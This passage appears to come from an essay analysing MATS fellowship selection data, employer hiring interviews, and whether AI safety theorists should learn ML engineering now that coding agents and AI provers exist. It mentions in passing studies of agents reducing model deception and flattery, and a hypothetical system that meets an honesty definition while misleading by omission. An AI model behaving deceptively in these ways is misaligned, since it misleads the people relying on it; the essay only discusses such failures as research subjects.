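Each coefficient is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds when a score rises by one standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between an average applicant and one who scores higher than five in six of the others. In the interpretability group, the mathematics coefficient is 1.16, so such a rise multiplies the odds by e^1.16, or about 3.2. These streams ranked 41 of their 604 applicants, or 6.8%, which is odds of about 0.073. Multiplying by 3.2 gives odds of 0.23, or a chance of about 19%. The same rise in ML engineering multiplies the odds by e^0.23, or 1.26, and raises the chance to only about 8.4%.

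This is the best evidence in the analysis that mathematics can matter more than ML engineering, even in streams open to Empirical applicants. But only 325 of the 604 applicants had complete scores, and the streams ranked perhaps 20 of those. That is very few for estimating five coefficients, and the analysis gives no margins of error for them.

It also names only two of the eight interpretability streams. If Riechers and Shai's stream is one of the other six, some of the +1.16 may reflect what theorists want from their own fellows. If all eight streams mainly run experiments, the result would be more surprising and would suggest that a strong mathematician should consider interpretability even if she has done little engineering.

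In the text, mathematics has a strongly negative weight for control and oversight streams, but in the table its weight is +0.15. According to the overview of the whole analysis, these streams valued software engineering and soft skills, which fits the table. Another summary refers to a group of "foundational" streams that valued ML engineering, but the regressions contain no such group. The negative weight and the "foundational" group may both be left over from an earlier version. The text's claim about mathematics isn't a good reason for a mathematician to avoid oversight streams.

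ML engineering has a positive coefficient in all three groups, which is another reason to doubt the weight of zero from the combined data.

The evidence about theory mentors is much thinner. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares mentors' rankings of applicants with the applicants' Empirical scores. Ngo's listing requires no qualifications, but the applicants he ranked higher tended to have higher mathematics scores (a correlation of +0.67 among 13 people). Demski's ranking correlated only weakly with the Empirical score (+0.15, also with 13 people), and ARC's correlated negatively (−0.52, with six). For each stream, the analysis reports at most one correlation with a particular skill, the strongest of five, so some will be large by chance. Six people are also far too few to show what ARC looks for.

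### The coding test and mentors' ratings

Applicants to three earlier cohorts took the same commercial coding test, made by CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their results with admission decisions and with mentors' ratings of the fellows.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows with a test score and a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
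| 7 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The test predicted admission fairly well, as expected, since reviewers had the scores when they made their decisions. It didn't predict ratings; across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between scores and ratings was about −0.09, with a margin of error from roughly −0.23 to +0.05. The author recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. According to the applicant who joined OpenAI's stream, MATS used a different test in the autumn round, mostly about evaluating language models' answers.

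However, selecting people on a test can hide its value. Suppose a fellow's work depends equally on coding and judgement, and applicants get one point for each skill they are strong in. In a pool with equal numbers of all four types, strong coders average 1.5 points and weak coders 0.5. If a programme rejects everyone weak in both, strong coders still average 1.5, but the remaining weak coders all have strong judgement and average 1, so the gap halves. If the people strong in both then take jobs elsewhere, every remaining fellow has exactly one point, and coding appears to make no difference.

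In MATS's data, the Empirical score predicted rankings with an AUC of 0.82 among all Empirical applicants but only 0.68 among those at stage 3. Part of that drop is automatic, because MATS used the score to decide whose applications the streams would see.

Among people MATS had admitted, better coders didn't get better ratings. That is a good reason not to choose between two strong candidates by their coding scores. But it is weak evidence about how people who can hardly program would have done, because MATS probably admitted few of them.

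One comparison seems to support the test, though the two groups differed in far more than coding. In summer 2026 MATS let 14 people into stage 3 because their coding scores were in the top 10%. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had reached stage 3 by the usual route. The strong coders averaged 2.55 on the Empirical score, while the comparison group averaged 0.06.

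The ratings are also an imprecise measure of good work. Mentors score fellows on skill in their subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts and barely correlated with reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans. The analysis doesn't report theorists' ratings separately, and none of the four scores measures how well a theorist judges whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real systems, the task ML knowledge should help with most.

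### How to find out whether ML training helps theorists

MATS would learn more about its selection if it sometimes admitted people its scores would have excluded. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that, over two years, a Yale student group's interview rankings did not appear to predict how engaged its fellows became. One autumn the group admitted everyone it interviewed, which let it follow low scorers too. MATS can't admit everyone, but its theory mentors could fill a few places by lottery from applicants with strong mathematics and little ML, and compare them with the rest.

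Even then, a difference wouldn't show that ML training had caused it. Theorists who have learned ML may also be more curious, or have had more time and better teachers. To test the training, a programme could choose half of its incoming theorists by lottery and give them a month of ML. The other half would spend the month on mathematics or their research problem, because that is what a theorist gives up to attend a bootcamp. A year or two later, specialists who didn't know who had taken the course would judge whether each person's results were correct and important, and whether the assumptions behind them fit the systems they were about. The organisers would need to report outcomes separately for different kinds of theory, since a month of ML could help a fellow at ARC but not one of Demski's.

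The main obstacle to a trial is the small number of theorists. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Detecting half a standard deviation would therefore take 64 people in each group, or 128 in all. Even if all 36 Theory applicants with offers in summer 2026 had joined theory streams, MATS would need four cohorts of that size. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 356 people, or ten cohorts, which would take more than three years at the three fellowships a year MATS now plans. By then, the ML training being tested might be out of date for newcomers.

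## What employers want as AI takes over coding and proof

A trial of ML training for theorists would take years, but employers have to decide whom to hire now. MATS has interviewed employers about hiring twice. Around the time of the second study, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) began improving rapidly, and in 2026 AI systems started to settle major open problems in mathematics. Both affect how a theorist should spend a spare month.

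### Two rounds of interviews

In early 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues at MATS held 31 anonymous interviews, lasting half an hour to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. Their report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and often start new lines of research; Christiano is one example. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

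For the second study, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. One person conducted all the interviews and wrote up his impressions, and MATS stresses that the result is "not a quantitative study".

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 | What employers then expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | First choice of AI companies' safety teams, small organisations and academia | Strong preference in technical research | Fewer junior jobs carrying out technical work, within two to five years |
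| Connector | Few organisations interested, unless the person had a strong record | Lower than for Iterators | More valuable within two years, according to most technical organisations |
| Amplifier | First choice of organisations with 10–30 staff | Growing | Skill with people to matter more, within two to five years |

A Connector isn't the same as a theorist. According to yams and colleagues, most Connectors could design and run experiments, and there were few openings for theoretical work that isn't about current kinds of AI. Someone who proves theorems about trust between reasoners, as Demski's fellows might, doesn't fit any of the three types well.

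The low demand for Connectors in 2024 is also hard to interpret. One reader compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and needed people to pursue it, so they would have reported little demand for Connectors even if the field badly needed new ideas.

The forecast that Connectors will become more valuable is plausible but has little evidence behind it. MATS chose the organisations and doesn't say how many made the prediction. In 2024, interviewees had not consistently made the same prediction. When a reader asked how well the first study had held up, the second study's author replied that nobody had formally checked. His impression was that AI companies still wanted Iterators but expected AI to replace most of their skills within a few years, so the companies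 were looking for people who were also partly Connectors.

Most employers wanted Iterators both times, which seems to favour a month of engineering over a month of mathematics, though a month of either probably isn't enough. In 2024 a capable person from outside the field could need six months or more of training before an organisation could use them as an Iterator. A month of mathematics would help even less with that job, and it wouldn't make someone a Connector either. Interviewees said conceptual skill comes mostly from knowing the literature well and arguing regularly with other researchers.

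The studies therefore support the month of engineering for a theorist who needs a job soon and can already run simple experiments. MATS Research still lists bootcamp-style ML training among the gaps that employers want filled. A theorist who won't be looking for work for several years would probably gain more by spending the month on a research problem with someone who criticises her choices.

### When an agent can run the experiment

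Coding agents weaken the case for a theorist to learn ML engineering. The main argument for bootcamps was that theorists who can code test ideas faster, but people who can't code can now get much of that speed from agents. In a hypothetical project with five weeks of coding, training that doubles a theorist's coding speed would save 2.5 weeks. If an agent can do all the coding in half a week, the same training would save at most half a week.

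Agents can run experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose and test ways of training models to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures. However, public tests already measured these failures, so the agents had a score to improve.

Some evidence also suggests that people can direct experiments without writing code. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts to work on problems in AI research. The experts described each experiment in words, and a coding agent wrote the program, ran it and reported the results. The researchers also tested AI models in the experts' role, to see whether separating design from coding held a model back. On a scale where 1 is the efficiency of the best expert, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.84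 when a separate agent did the coding and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the margin of error. However, all 24 experts had research experience related to their problems, so the study doesn't show how a mathematician who has never trained a network would have done.

People MATS Research interviewed gave a reason to expect her to do worse. They said senior engineers use AI tools far more effectively than juniors do. Senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept it uncritically and end up with tangled code that someone has to rewrite. MATS suggests that automation may therefore raise the standard people have to meet. A theorist who can't read code is in a weaker position than a junior engineer.

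These are impressions from late 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since. Badly organised code also matters less for theorists than for companies. It causes the most trouble in large programs that many people share for years, while a theorist may need a 200-line script that she will use only once. A bigger concern for her is well-organised code that tests something other than what she meant to test.

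For example, suppose she asks an agent whether the 64 numbers in a network's internal state encode some property of the input. The agent fits a linear regression on 100 inputs and reports that the internal state explains 65% of the variation in the property. But 64 columns of random numbers would, on average, also explain about 65% of the variation in 100 data points (64/99). The result is therefore not evidence that the state encodes the property, even if the code has no bugs. She can find the mistake by asking how the same regression does on new inputs, or what happens when the agent shuffles the data, as Shai and colleagues did when they looked for their fractal.

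Asking those questions takes some statistics, a reading knowledge of ML and experience with misleading experimental results, but not fluent PyTorch. So agents have reduced the value of learning to write training code quickly much more than the value of learning to lead experiments. A theorist who still wants a month of practice could let an agent write most of the code and spend the time predicting results, planting errors and seeing which ones she notices.

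### What tests of research judgement have measured

Employers expect judgement, often called taste, to be the skill that stays scarce, and researchers have begun to test how much of it AI systems have. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. AI systems do much better on tests of tactical taste than of strategic taste.

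Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended problems, on topics such as choosing training data, and gave each person or model 40 hours of computing on one processor. They measured how much less computing a model needed than the best expert to reach the same score, so a model that needs 20 hours to match the expert's 40 has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they compared only the quality of the final results, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no acceleration.

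The problems suited AI because each had a clear score that was quick to compute. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. Theorists often work without any score. For example, someone studying whether a network has goals must first decide what would count as having one.

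Models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much identical runs differed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point and a model tries 20 changes that have no effect, the best one will score about 1.9 points above average by luck.

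None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this is poor evidence that people are more inventive. The study also doesn't test the choice of problem.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing strategic taste. Models had to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments, and the paper compared their picks with experienced researchers' preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree about 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

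However, the researchers' own judgements were inconsistent, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Agreement reached 77% in the benchmark because it kept pairs that people felt confident about after discussion and gave clearly different scores. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators was unsure whether good taste on problems with checkable answers will carry over to problems without them. This uncertainty makes it harder to predict AI's strategic judgement from its rapid progress on experiments.

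*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead used later research as the standard. It gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions well but the specific approaches much less well. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates other researchers, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

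*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant measurements for philosophers. The index combines LMCA, the test of judging arguments, with a test of consistency and a test of decision theory. A model fails a consistency question if, for example, it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and has an estimated ceiling of 85, while the other two tests count for 20% each and have ceilings of about 100, so the highest realistic score is about 91. In August 2026 the best model scored 73.6, and scores had been rising steadily since late 2024.

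Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. Many of these questions concern agents that interact with copies of themselves, a topic in which few people have any training. A philosopher who can only answer such questions no longer has a rare skill. The ability to judge whether an argument is good remains rarer, though Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to approach the ceiling on LMCA within about a year.

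### When AI can also prove the theorem

The argument about coding also applies to mathematics. In 2026 an AI system disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when a function made of polynomials has an inverse made of polynomials. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* classified most of these advances as counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. Even so, theorists would be unwise to base a career on AI failing at hard proofs.

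Advice to put mathematics first relies on proof skill being scarce because it is slow to acquire. If an AI can prove any clearly stated theorem that a doctoral student could, the student's ability to find the proof is worth less to an employer. Kosoy has asked applicants for original theorems, but these also become harder to use as evidence of ability, because a mentor can't easily tell how much of the proof an applicant found.

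But someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose a theorist defines an honest house seller as one that never says anything false. An AI proves that a training method produces honest sellers, and proof-checking software confirms every step. A seller could still meet the definition by praising the new kitchen and never mentioning the damp. The proof checker can't detect this because the error is in the definition. The theorist has to read the formal statement closely and think about what people want from honesty to notice the error. She therefore needs mathematical maturity and some philosophy, even if she never finds a proof herself.

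Several people in the field have drawn a similar conclusion. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (March 2026) argued that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which matter. He thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement about this within 18 months, a forecast that runs until September 2027. He also wanted funders to stop paying for people whose main contribution is implementation.

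*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by a mathematician whose colleagues fear for their jobs, drew a range of answers from people who work on alignment. One commenter thought many problems in agent foundations were too badly defined or too hard to hand to mathematicians, and gave the example of counterlogicals, which concern what would follow if a true mathematical statement were false. An agent might need them to consider what would happen if its program did something that it provably won't do. There is no agreed list of the properties a theory of counterlogicals should have, so there is no theorem for an AI to prove yet. A working mathematician agreed with the commenter.

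Other commenters disagreed about mathematical training. One thought mathematics was good preparation for alignment research but wouldn't recommend spending most of one's training time on it. Another thought that controlling AI depends on a mathematical theory of minds, and that mathematicians are therefore more important than ever. The post describes amateurs getting career-making proofs from chatbots, but a reply said the big breakthroughs were coming from "strong professionals", and neither offered data. If the reply is right, mathematics resembles engineering, where experts gain the most from AI.

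Another mathematician is building a public collection of alignment problems for mathematicians. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of these problems while he was writing a survey. Since AI can produce many open problems as well as proofs, a theorist who can tell which problems are relevant to real systems may be more useful than one who can solve them all.

### Who directs the automated research

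ARC's theorists already use AI extensively, and the organisation wants engineers to take this further. On its hiring page, ARC invites automation engineers to express interest but says it has no concrete timeline for whether or when it would hire any. Christiano is more definite in *Returning to ARC*, where he says he wants an automation lead to build better tools, organise ARC's use of AI, and secure access to models and computing power. He also warns that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop", meaning work that looks good in the short term but isn't. ARC still treats empirical ML experience as optional for its researchers, so it is looking for separate engineers rather than asking its theorists to become engineers.

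A larger employer is making a similar bet. In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, launched a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, *Import AI 461*, 2026). Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a start-up was already called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). According to its launch announcement, it planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to invest heavily in automation.

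They argue that theory becomes more useful when AI produces a lot of research, because it gives people a second way to reject bad ideas. Suppose an AI suggests 100 methods, of which 10 work, and an experiment passes those 10 along with a fifth of the other 90. About 36% of the 28 methods left work. If a theoretical check also passes all 10 working methods but only a fifth of the remaining failures, fewer than four failures are left, and about 74% of the surviving methods work. The benefit is smaller if both checks tend to miss the same failures, as they might if they rely on the same bad definition. A theorist who understands how the experiments work is more likely to notice a shared flaw like this.

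Resolution has the money to hire. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in basic funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution has also taken on an agent foundations team that intends to continue the tradition associated with MIRI. Pure theorists therefore have at least one large potential employer that didn't exist in 2024, when MATS found few openings for them.

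Few of these jobs will go to beginners. Sequent's founders say in their launch announcement that it takes long experience and intensive mentorship to learn which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that AI can't yet choose them as well as the best researchers can. Yet they don't currently plan to recruit people who still need much mentoring, and they worry about the effect on that group. MATS Research found that other organisations also hire people who need little supervision, because they have too few senior staff to supervise juniors. Newcomers will mostly have to develop their judgement in a doctorate or a fellowship first. Even that may not convince employers quickly, since some employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently.
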